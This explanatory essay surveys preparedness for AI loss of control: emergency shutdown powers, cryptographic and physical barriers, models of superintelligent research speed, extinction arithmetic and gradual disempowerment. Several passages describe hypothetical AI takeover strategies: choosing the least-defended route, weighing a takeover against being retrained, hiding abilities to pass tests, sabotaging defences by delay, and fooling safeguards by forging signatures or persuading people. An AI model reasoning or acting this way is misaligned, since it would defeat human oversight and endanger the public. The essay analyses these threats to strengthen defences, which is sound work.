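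Britain's science department includes loss-of-control scenarios in its register of AI risks, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. The National Risk Register lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. Asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, another minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to research by AISI. Research helps with detection, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to shut a system down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker reported in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The UK Government (2026) has since asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the law behind its response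 to emergencies. The review would be an opportunity to add those powers.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill has two large gaps. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow for an agent that is disconnecting cities. It also doesn't cover structured tests or systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it wouldn't have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

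OpenAI's teams also rehearse for possible emergencies, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Executives at several companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. But Curi reports that their planning is mainly about educating members of Congress before the political reaction, which won't help engineers decide when to disconnect a data centre. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed procedures for raising the alarm and regular practice in using them.

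A government's powers also stop at its border. An American order can reach a company that runs its model on its own computers, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, but not a copy of an open-weight model running in a country that refuses to help. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no single nation could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. A government that switched off foreign networks without warning might appear to be attacking.

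The World Internet Conference recommends specialist contacts in each country, agreed deadlines for responding, and joint exercises. It cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 in which several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during an outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could test whether an official in one country can reach someone in another with the authority to shut down a data centre, and how many hours that takes.

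## Do physical and mathematical limits bound what a superintelligence could do?

To prevent an irreversible loss of control, Gruetzemacher would rely on limits that no AI system can get around, however intelligent. If no cable or radio link connects the grid agent to a breaker, the agent can't send that breaker a command, whatever its goals. Enough barriers like this would cap the harm from any system, aligned or not.

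Gruetzemacher gives two examples. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations could keep a manual shut-off that nobody can override through a network. The first relies mostly on mathematics and the second on physics, and events in late 2026 affected them differently.

### How high the limits are

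*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists limits that would apply to any superintelligence. No signal travels faster than light. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, a maximum speed for computation, and a maximum amount of information that fits in a given space. Some problems cannot be solved by any general method, and others may take too long to solve.

Some of these limits are very strong. At room temperature, a computer uses at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it erases one bit. Suppose an AI system tries to find a 256-bit encryption key by testing every possibility, and erases just one bit per test:

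energy = 2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun would have to shine for about two trillion times the present age of the universe to supply that much energy. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid this energy requirement, but nobody has built one at close to the necessary scale. The calculation also applies only to an attacker who tries every key. An attacker with a mathematical shortcut would need far less energy, and for most ciphers nobody has proved that none exists.

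Prediction has limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they swamp the forecast, and that quantum effects make some of the uncertainty impossible to remove. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a million times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only

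2 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 40 days

A superintelligence couldn't plan a blackout a year ahead to coincide with a storm, but it could wait for a storm and react faster than the grid operators. This is one reason limits on prediction don't provide much safety.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses limits that an AI system might reach sooner as it improves itself, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Any of these could slow or stop its improvement, but they could also be far above human level. A system could do the work of a million expert engineers at a hundred times their speed without breaking any law of physics. The limits are therefore more useful for designing particular barriers than for predicting that a superintelligence will be weak.

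Mathematics limits the defenders as well. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Therefore no program can determine, for every possible AI system, whether it will ever do harm, because someone could write a system that does harm only when some other program stops. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as Claude did for the software libraries, and they can still physically disconnect a system.

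### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer found none of the last-resort options against a rogue AI system likely to be reliable, but he is more hopeful about barriers built in advance. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They build on a 2025 framework by Geist and Moon, also at RAND, for identifying what even a superintelligent computer can't do.

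Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. The engineers start with primitives, which are building blocks grounded in physics or mathematics, such as ciphers. They combine the primitives into protocols and adopt practices that keep the result usable for people. In a threat model, they specify exactly what the attacker can do, so that "secure" has a definite meaning. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't expect perfect protection. They want an attack to take a lot of time and resources, and they want to raise the chance that somebody notices it.

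In their example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI system called AIvan tries to intercept it. They assume greater and greater abilities for AIvan, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and add a defence each time:

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key offline | Finding the key on a networked computer | AIvan has no connection to the key |
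| Put the equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure | Picking up its stray radio signals | Metal blocks radio waves |
| Use post-quantum encryption | Working out the key with a quantum computer | A mathematical problem that experts believe is hard |
| Use a one-time pad | Breaking the code with unlimited computing power | The coded text reveals nothing about the message except its length |

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Suppose Alice works in the grid's control room and Bob works at a substation. She sends him the word SHUT to tell him to keep a breaker closed. To encrypt it, she numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the random key QMXB letter by letter, starting again from A whenever she passes Z. The result is ITRU, and Bob subtracts the key to get SHUT back.

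AIvan intercepts ITRU and tries every key. One of them, QMXB, gives SHUT, but UENH gives OPEN, which would tell Bob to cut the power. Other keys give every other four-letter word. For any message m and coded text c, exactly one of the 26⁴ equally likely keys turns m into c, so

P(c | m) = 1 ÷ 26⁴ for every m, and therefore P(m | c) = P(m)

AIvan knows no more about which word Alice sent than he did before he intercepted ITRU. A faster computer wouldn't help, because ITRU contains no further information about the word. New physics would help only if it let him predict the random key or read it from a distance.

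The proof assumes that Alice and Bob keep the key secret and never use it twice. If they reuse it, AIvan can subtract one coded text from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. In the 1940s, Soviet suppliers issued some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages.

A one-time pad also doesn't stop tampering. If AIvan guesses that Alice sent SHUT, he can change ITRU to EBBO without knowing the key, and Bob will read OPEN. So Alice and Bob also need an authentication code, a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered the message. Some of these codes, like the pad, use a fresh secret key for each message, and they limit the chance of a successful forgery regardless of the attacker's computing power.

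### People and existing weapons

If the cipher were perfect, AIvan would do better to persuade Alice than to attack the cipher. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning ways around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and might expose the attacker, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret among them.

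Geometry can be used to divide a secret. The secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and five people each get a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the number. One person's point fits every possible secret equally well, so AIvan learns nothing from it, however intelligent he is. In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders to make the fit exactly equal.

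Suppose instead that all five have to approve an action, and that AIvan has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each one. If the chances are independent, he succeeds with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 attempts. Both figures depend on independence. If all five obey the same manager and AIvan can imitate her voice, his chance may be close to 20 per cent again. He could also try 1,000 such teams and have about a 27 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one, but nearly every team would include someone who refused and could raise the alarm.

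A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum considers this the strongest part of the RAND paper but doubts most of the rest, because people have already defeated many of the safeguards it recommends. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. Physical barriers like this one depend heavily on what people do around them, so they can fail without any law of physics being broken.

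The critic also thinks the barriers would have to cover far too much. An AI system might kill 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, to frighten everyone else into submission. It could try to use existing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food and water, or take over self-driving cars. Securing one of these with a perfect cipher wouldn't protect the others, and securing today's equipment wouldn't stop a weapon based on undiscovered science.

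The safeguards also might not be ready in time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to re-examine them repeatedly, which could take years. That would be too slow in a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks. And governments may start too late, since many officials aren't convinced the danger is real.

Even so, the critic thinks the idea shouldn't be dismissed. In informal experiments in the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI system trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often won, which may have persuaded many researchers that containment was hopeless, but some gatekeepers held out. The experiments also tested only one gatekeeper at a time, so they don't show how a group would do. The critic adds that, unlike alignment, barriers at the point of harm would also protect against terrorists, hostile states and anyone who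 removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, if the barriers worked.

### Intelligence, knowledge and access

How much time defenders have depends partly on how quickly a superintelligence could turn ideas into power over the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone wouldn't do it quickly. He separates intelligence from knowledge and from what he calls control, meaning the actions that the AI system itself can carry out with its permissions, tools and connections. "Access" is a less confusing word for this. He gives each a score from 0 to 1 and combines them:

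competence = IKC + KC + C

Here, I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for access. The last term covers harm that requires no understanding, such as when a faulty program with access to every breaker disconnects them all. KC covers known procedures, like following a manual to disable the grid's protective equipment. IKC covers new methods that a system works out for itself.

The formula equals C × (1 + K + IK), so reducing access (C) to zero eliminates all the harm, while reducing intelligence (I) to zero eliminates at most a third. This difference results from how Luuk built the formula and isn't evidence that access matters more. He describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. It also leaves out the important possibility that a more intelligent system may be better at getting access by hacking or persuasion. Luuk addresses this separately by asking what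 would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within about two weeks.

The system would need to start with enough knowledge or get it quickly, then quickly turn that knowledge into access and use the access to do harm. There are three main routes. The system might get control of a dangerous weapon or machine that already exists, as the RAND paper's critic fears. It might do everything digitally, where it can test ideas at the speed of a computer. Or it might have to invent something physical, which Luuk expects to be slow because experiments take time.

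### The advantage of choosing better experiments

Luuk models research as a search through hypotheses, only some of which are productive. An agent with selection skill β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, then

chance that a test is productive = β + (1 − β)r

Take a superintelligent agent with a skill of 0.9, an ordinary one with a skill of 0.1, and a field in which a tenth of the hypotheses are productive:

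- superintelligent agent: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91
- ordinary agent: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19
- speed advantage: 0.91 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.8

The advantage is larger in harder fields. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the advantage rises to about 8.3, and it cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If half are productive, it falls to 1.7, because random guesses then succeed half the time.

The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on setting the ordinary agent's skill at 0.1. If human scientists in an unfamiliar field had a skill of 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Nobody has measured their actual skill. The useful finding is that choosing better experiments can't make each one finish sooner.

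Luuk tested the argument in a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. In the four scenarios below, he added 900 useless hypotheses, and the agents started with a tenth of the real knowledge. Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In one digital and one physical scenario, he also put authorisation barriers in front of the ten hypotheses with the most others depending on them. A test behind a barrier took 20 times as long in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one.

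| Scenario | Time, skill 0.1 | Time, skill 0.9 | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no barriers | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with barriers | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no barriers | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The times are averages over 100 runs. In the digital scenario, the barriers made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so it spent most of its time waiting for approval.

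But a smaller advantage doesn't necessarily mean safety, since the superintelligent agent with barriers still finished sooner than the ordinary agent without them. Safety also depends on how long the delays last in real time. If a digital test takes one second, the superintelligent agent needs less than a minute even with barriers, so a twenty-second barrier gives almost no protection. The extra 41 units equal the delay from about two barriers, so if each barrier instead required an hour of checking by a person, the agent would need about two hours, long enough for somebody to disconnect it.

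The simulation also assumes that no agent can get past a barrier without waiting. Luuk acknowledges that if a superintelligence could always find a way around the barriers, limiting access would be futile and only alignment would be left. He answers that it would have to find a flaw, be able to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and that each depends on how people build the particular system.

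### Whether every experiment takes a fixed time

Luuk says the model's strongest assumption is that a test takes a fixed amount of time. A superintelligence might invent a faster instrument, find a quicker substitute for an experiment or test several hypotheses at once. He replies that testing a new instrument would also take time. That is true, but scientists would only have to test each new instrument once.

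In the physical scenario without barriers, the superintelligent agent takes 979 units, or about ten tests. Suppose it first spends 500 units developing an instrument that makes every later test ten times faster:

total time = 500 + 979 ÷ 10 ≈ 598
speed advantage = 8,753 ÷ 598 ≈ 15

This already exceeds the supposed ceiling of 9, and a longer research programme would benefit more. The ceiling therefore applies only if both agents' experiments are equally slow, as Luuk's formula assumes.

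The history of protein research supports both sides. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many of these shapes in minutes, but to learn how, it needed about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over roughly five decades. A superintelligence would start with all the data that people have already collected, and might use it to answer other questions just as quickly.

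Running experiments in parallel has limited benefit because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a project has ten steps that each take a week and depend on the one before, it takes ten weeks however many laboratories work on it. Running many laboratories would also require money, equipment and permission, which governments can restrict.

Luuk illustrates how long confirmation can take with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But an attacker doesn't need a physicist's standard of proof. If a superintelligence had ten designs for a virus and expected one to work, it could release all ten. The time that experiments take is a good reason to doubt that a system could invent and build a new physical weapon within hours, but a weaker reason to expect people to have years to respond.

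### When hard problems turn out to be easier

AI systems can do mathematics without a laboratory, and in 2026 they made two kinds of discovery that matter for these safeguards. The first concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2ⁿ steps. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n.

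In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that their models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof and a method whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were n ÷ log₂ n, for example, a problem with 1,024 variables would take about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴.

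The actual methods have no such practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store such a puzzle. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, pointed out that the result also leaves open whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

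The refutation shows that AI can overturn a hardness conjecture on which researchers had based many other results, although it doesn't break a cipher. A safeguard that assumes a problem is hard stops being safe if somebody finds an easier method.

The second discovery concerned cryptography in use on the internet. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in some of it while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed. The companies withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also concluded that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent.

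The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now, and that they have restricted access to the research. This is a sensible response, but the new standards, like the encryption they replace, rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proved are hard. The switch also won't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decode later.

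In the RAND example, these discoveries weaken the case for relying on post-quantum encryption against a superintelligence, even though the current standards remain unbroken. They don't affect the one-time pad, because its security proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. A better algorithm also wouldn't help AIvan defeat the secret divided into points on a line, or a breaker with no cable to the agent's computers.

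They also weaken part of Luuk's argument. He accepts that mathematics can advance without experiments, but adds that a theorem gives a system no physical power until somebody builds something with it. When the theorem breaks a cipher, very little may need to be built. If a barrier checks a digital signature before letting a command through, a system that learned to forge the signature could get commands through immediately. The barrier would hold better if a person also had to turn a key at the substation.

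Gruetzemacher's robots have the same problem if they check their authorisations with a signature that a superintelligence could forge. They could use one-time authentication codes instead, but somebody would have to supply each robot with fresh secret keys. Distributing one-time keys across the whole internet would be impractical, because every message needs a key at least as long as itself, but it is feasible for a few important links. A control room that sends a substation 10,000 commands a day, each 100 bytes long, would use 1 megabyte of key a day, so a 64-gigabyte drive would last about 175 years. The company would need to check the drive for malicious software before plugging it in, because Stuxnet probably got into the Iranian plant on a removable drive.

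## Are there catastrophes that only control can prevent?

People who consider control indispensable rarely object to hospital generators or respirators. They worry that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave no survivors to use them.

Toner, who prefers preparing for misuse to restricting AI indefinitely, leaves AI takeover out of her argument. She considers adaptation buffers a variation on how people have usually coped with powerful new tools in the wrong hands. She is much less confident that adapting would work against AI takeover, because people have never had to cope with machines more capable than themselves.

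MIRI's *The Problem*, an introductory essay from 2025, is far more pessimistic. The institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively soon, and they want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The essay is mainly about alignment, but it supplies the premises for an argument against relying on harm limitation:

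1. Some failures have no ceiling short of extinction.
2. A capable adversary chooses the route that people have defended least.
3. Nobody learns from a catastrophe that leaves no recovery.
4. If AI systems run the defences, people have to control those systems too.

If all four are true, people can survive the worst failures only by preventing them.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could make the Earth uninhabitable within months without hating anyone, if it multiplied its factories and power stations fast enough for their waste and heat to do so. It could also prepare several ways of taking over and try them all at once, and "only one of them needs to work". Developers normally improve AI systems by trial and error, which won't work if the first serious mistake kills everybody. MIRI also rejects plans to have unaligned AI systems align a superintelligence, and the same doubt applies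 to using unaligned systems to guard a network or design a vaccine.

MIRI accepts that a superintelligence locked away deep underground with no connections could be harmless. But it would also be useless, and companies build AI because they want it to have large effects.

### What the worst case does to the sums

An unlikely disaster can account for most of the expected harm if it is big enough. As an invented example, take a 1 per cent chance of an AI-aided pandemic that kills a million people, and a 0.01 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills all eight billion:

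pandemic: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths
extinction: 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

Extinction is a hundred times less likely here, but it accounts for eighty times as many expected deaths. This changes which measures look worthwhile:

| Measure | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the pandemic at 100,000 deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
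| Halve the chance of extinction | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Turn a tenth of extinctions into disasters that kill a billion | 800,000 | 730,000 | 70,000 |

Halving the chance of extinction saves over forty times as many lives as capping the pandemic. But preparation, in the bottom row, is also a form of harm limitation, and it saves nearly eight times as many lives as the cap. To save as many lives as halving the chance of extinction, preparation would have to turn about 57 per cent of extinctions into disasters that kill a billion people.

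The result depends little on the figure of 0.01 per cent, because halving the chance of extinction would save more lives than capping the pandemic as long as that chance was above about one in 444,000. It depends much more on whether anybody knows how to halve the chance. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, a control programme that reduced it by only a hundredth would save 8,000 lives on average, slightly fewer than the cap.

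These sums also include only people alive today. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it prevents future generations would give it still more weight.

### From disaster to extinction

A disaster could wreck the world economy without destroying civilisation, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask for a separate explanation of each step. For a misaligned system to cause extinction, training, testing, containment, government oversight and emergency intervention would typically have to fail in turn, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Some routes skip a few of these barriers. For example, a terrorist might use a system that follows instructions perfectly.

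They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering after one. With simpler symbols than theirs:

chance of an existential catastrophe = p(1 − Q) + r

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, after such a catastrophe, people avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of influence over their future. The chance of ending in one of those three outcomes without such a catastrophe is r. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these.

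If p is 1 per cent, Q is 99 per cent and r is zero, the result is 0.01 per cent, the same chance as in the table. Halving it could be done through better control, by reducing p to 0.5 per cent, or through better preparation, by raising Q to 99.5 per cent. The table therefore slightly understated the value of harm limitation, because in it only control could halve the chance of extinction.

However, if Q is only 5 per cent, raising it by the same half a percentage point barely reduces the result, from 0.95 per cent to 0.945 per cent. Whether preparation can substantially reduce the risk of extinction therefore depends on how safe the survivors of a first attack would be.

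Vermeer, the RAND researcher who examined last-resort responses to a rogue AI, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human wouldn't be easy. Even a virus that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. If the virus came from an accident or a terrorist attack, the survivors might well rebuild.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system in permanent control could take as long as it needed to find the survivors, and that past genocides show killers who control a territory don't need advanced technology. This is a good reply if the system can keep its own chips, power stations and factories working. A system that still depended on human engineers would be killing the people who maintain it, and the survivors' chances would be much better. So the first premise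 is most plausible for systems that can sustain themselves without people, and much less plausible for an AI-aided attack by a human group.

### Many routes, many steps

Suppose a hostile system can try to take over by hacking, with a 30 per cent chance of success, by releasing a virus, with a 10 per cent chance, or by manipulating officials, with a 2 per cent chance. If it picked at random, it would succeed 14 per cent of the time, but a capable system would choose hacking. If defenders cut the chance for hacking to 1 per cent, the system would switch to the virus. Its chance of success would then fall only from 30 to 10 per cent, although hacking had become thirty times less likely to work.

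If it tried all three at once and their outcomes were independent, its chance of success would fall from 38 per cent to 13 per cent. That reduction would be useful, but far smaller than the defenders might expect from looking at hacking alone.

Each route also has several steps, and defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of them. Suppose a takeover has to get past six barriers, with a 20 per cent chance at each. If the barriers fail independently, its chance of getting past all six is 0.2⁶, or about one in 15,600. But barriers can share a weakness, like the five people who obeyed the same manager, so Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring independence from the number of barriers. If all six rely on the same AI model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden flaw in it opens them all, the chance of a takeover rises to about 5 per cent. Replacing two of the six with barriers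 that don't use the model would cut that to about 0.2 per cent, while adding several more that do use it would leave it at about 5 per cent.

Different routes to catastrophe may also share steps. Whether a system hacks, releases a virus or manipulates officials, it needs to run on computers that people haven't turned off. Defenders who can reliably cut off its computing power are therefore partly protected even against routes they haven't thought of. This is probably the best answer to the worry about undefended routes, though a system that has already spread around the world may be very hard to cut off.

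### Whether doubt would hold a system back

The risk of failure gives an AI system a reason not to attempt a takeover. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, being shut down after a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to work for people at 0.3. It would then gain from an attempt only if its chance of success was above 30 per cent. Defences that cut that chance from 40 per cent to 20 per cent could therefore prevent the attempt entirely, even though an attempt would still succeed one time in five.

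This works only while the system has something to lose. If its developers plan to retrain it with different goals next month, continuing to work might be worth only 0.05 to it, so a 20 per cent chance of success would be well worth taking. MIRI expects a system with the wrong goals to treat retraining as an obstacle for much the same reason.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively. In that case, a system that doubted it would succeed would delay its attack but not abandon it, and the absence of an attack would be poor evidence of safety. The delay could still be very useful if people improved their defences faster than the system improved its plans.

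### Learning before it is too late

Since nobody can learn from extinction, people would have to learn enough from weaker systems to prevent it. When MIRI published *The Problem* on the LessWrong forum, commenters argued about whether this is possible. One compared a powerful AI system to a dragon that people raise in a city. The commenter argued that people can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but whether it grows up in a day or a decade, those lessons have to work the first time once it is strong enough to burn the city down.

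The same commenter imagined that two dozen things change between the harmless stage and the dangerous one. If researchers notice early signs of twelve changes and foresee six more, they still face six surprises.

A critic of this argument agreed that some risk would always remain, but saw no reason to assume that the lessons would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia because the differences between the two countries don't affect it. A third commenter added that carmakers can crash-test almost exact copies of the cars they sell, whereas satellite engineers can test parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity.

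The critic was most worried about systems that act against people on purpose. If the problem is an accidental fault in training, small failures should give useful warnings. But a system that is hiding its goals may pass a long series of tests in order to reassure people. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an accidental fault, and it led Anthropic to change its training.

More time would help with either sort of failure. Another thread of replies to *The Problem* considered a world in which AI systems about as capable as human experts exist for several years before anything far more capable appears. Researchers could study how misalignment arises in these systems and use them to work on alignment, and governments might take the danger more seriously. One commenter thought that such a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely.

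That estimate is only a personal judgement. A commenter closer to MIRI's view doubted that the hopeful scenarios were independent, since whatever made one fail might make the others fail too. Even so, the debate shows how much the third premise depends on the speed of AI development. Harm limitation could help by keeping early failures small enough to survive and study, but it wouldn't expose a deceptive system.

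### Defences that AI would have to build

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, has an ending in which superintelligent AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that this would be far from easy. In the scenario, people can expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin points out that defenders with such advanced technology should be much better at stopping a disease than we are today.

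A LessWrong post, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, replies that the defenders' technology would also come from AI. In the scenario, all the best systems have joined the same coalition. If a vaccine would prevent their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce one that works poorly. The post concludes that Buterin's hopes require power to be spread among many more independent systems.

This is a serious problem for any defence that people can't check, though they can check some. For example, nobody has to trust Claude's software proofs, because a computer checks every step. A clinical trial can test a vaccine, although that takes months. Sabotage by delay would be harder to spot, because if a system says it can't find a vaccine, people may be unable to tell whether one exists.

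Respirators, food stores and hand-operated breakers don't need AI. As a commenter on *The Problem* suggested, people could also use weaker, well-understood systems for jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. The fourth premise is therefore strongest against the most advanced defences, which may be the ones people need most against a superintelligence.

### Losing influence without a disaster

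The catastrophes discussed so far all start with an event, such as an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control of their future without any such event. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order.

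If AI systems do more of this work, those needs weaken. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster competitors, so it gives its AI systems more authority. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Similar pressures apply to culture, where AI could produce much of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship.

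No step in this process has to be dramatic. If people do 60 per cent of the valuable work in an economy and their share shrinks by a twentieth every year, then

after 20 years: 60 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 22 per cent
after 40 years: 60 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 8 per cent

The figures are invented, but they show why harm limitation is hard to apply to this kind of catastrophe. The share never falls by more than three percentage points in a year, so there is no sudden event, such as a blackout or an outbreak, to contain or slow.

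Direct control has trouble with this process too, because it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They propose some direct controls, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. But the more profitable it is to ignore such rules, the more companies will try to get round them, and countries that follow them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the rules to be mostly stopgaps.

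Protecting people in one part of society can make them more vulnerable in another. For example, a government could keep people fed by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then rely on the government when it no longer needed them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests one way the process could start. Teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone, but their work might reflect human values less well. Competition would then spread that kind of work through the economy.

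Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance and open conflict. People who expect to lose their influence might also react before they lose it, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by all withdrawing their money.

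Jedlička has good historical reason to expect resistance, but how much it achieved would depend heavily on its timing. In the example above, a general strike would stop 60 per cent of the work at the start and only 8 per cent after forty years. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with AI police might be able to predict protests and shut them down. People who want to keep their influence would do best to act while employers and governments still need them.

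Some preparation for ordinary disasters could help with this. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if people have permanently lost any realistic way to reverse it. They recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives to AI. Crews who can run the power grid by hand, for example, would let the region replace its grid agent if residents no longer wanted it. But the crews would have to keep practising for decades, even if the agent never failed.

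### Making a failure less bad

In the earlier calculations, the worst outcome was everyone's death. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that outcomes in which people lose control can differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. An uncontrolled superintelligence might run vast numbers of programs to do research or plan its expansion into space, and some of those programs might be able to suffer, though nobody knows whether they could.

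Gloor is especially concerned about near misses, in which developers almost succeed at alignment. They might tell a superintelligence to fill the universe with happy beings but misdescribe the conditions those beings need, which could create an immense number of miserable creatures. By his standard, this would be worse than a superintelligence that killed everyone while pursuing a goal unrelated to living things. Progress on alignment could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely if it stopped just short of success.

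His answer is to look for fail-safe measures, which make the outcome less bad if control fails. Developers could give a system a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over when the main one doesn't meet certain safety criteria. In early research they could use dummy goals, chosen so that little would go wrong if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. They could also concentrate safety work on the types of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering. These measures are forms of direct control, but they also limit harm because they are meant to work after other controls have failed.

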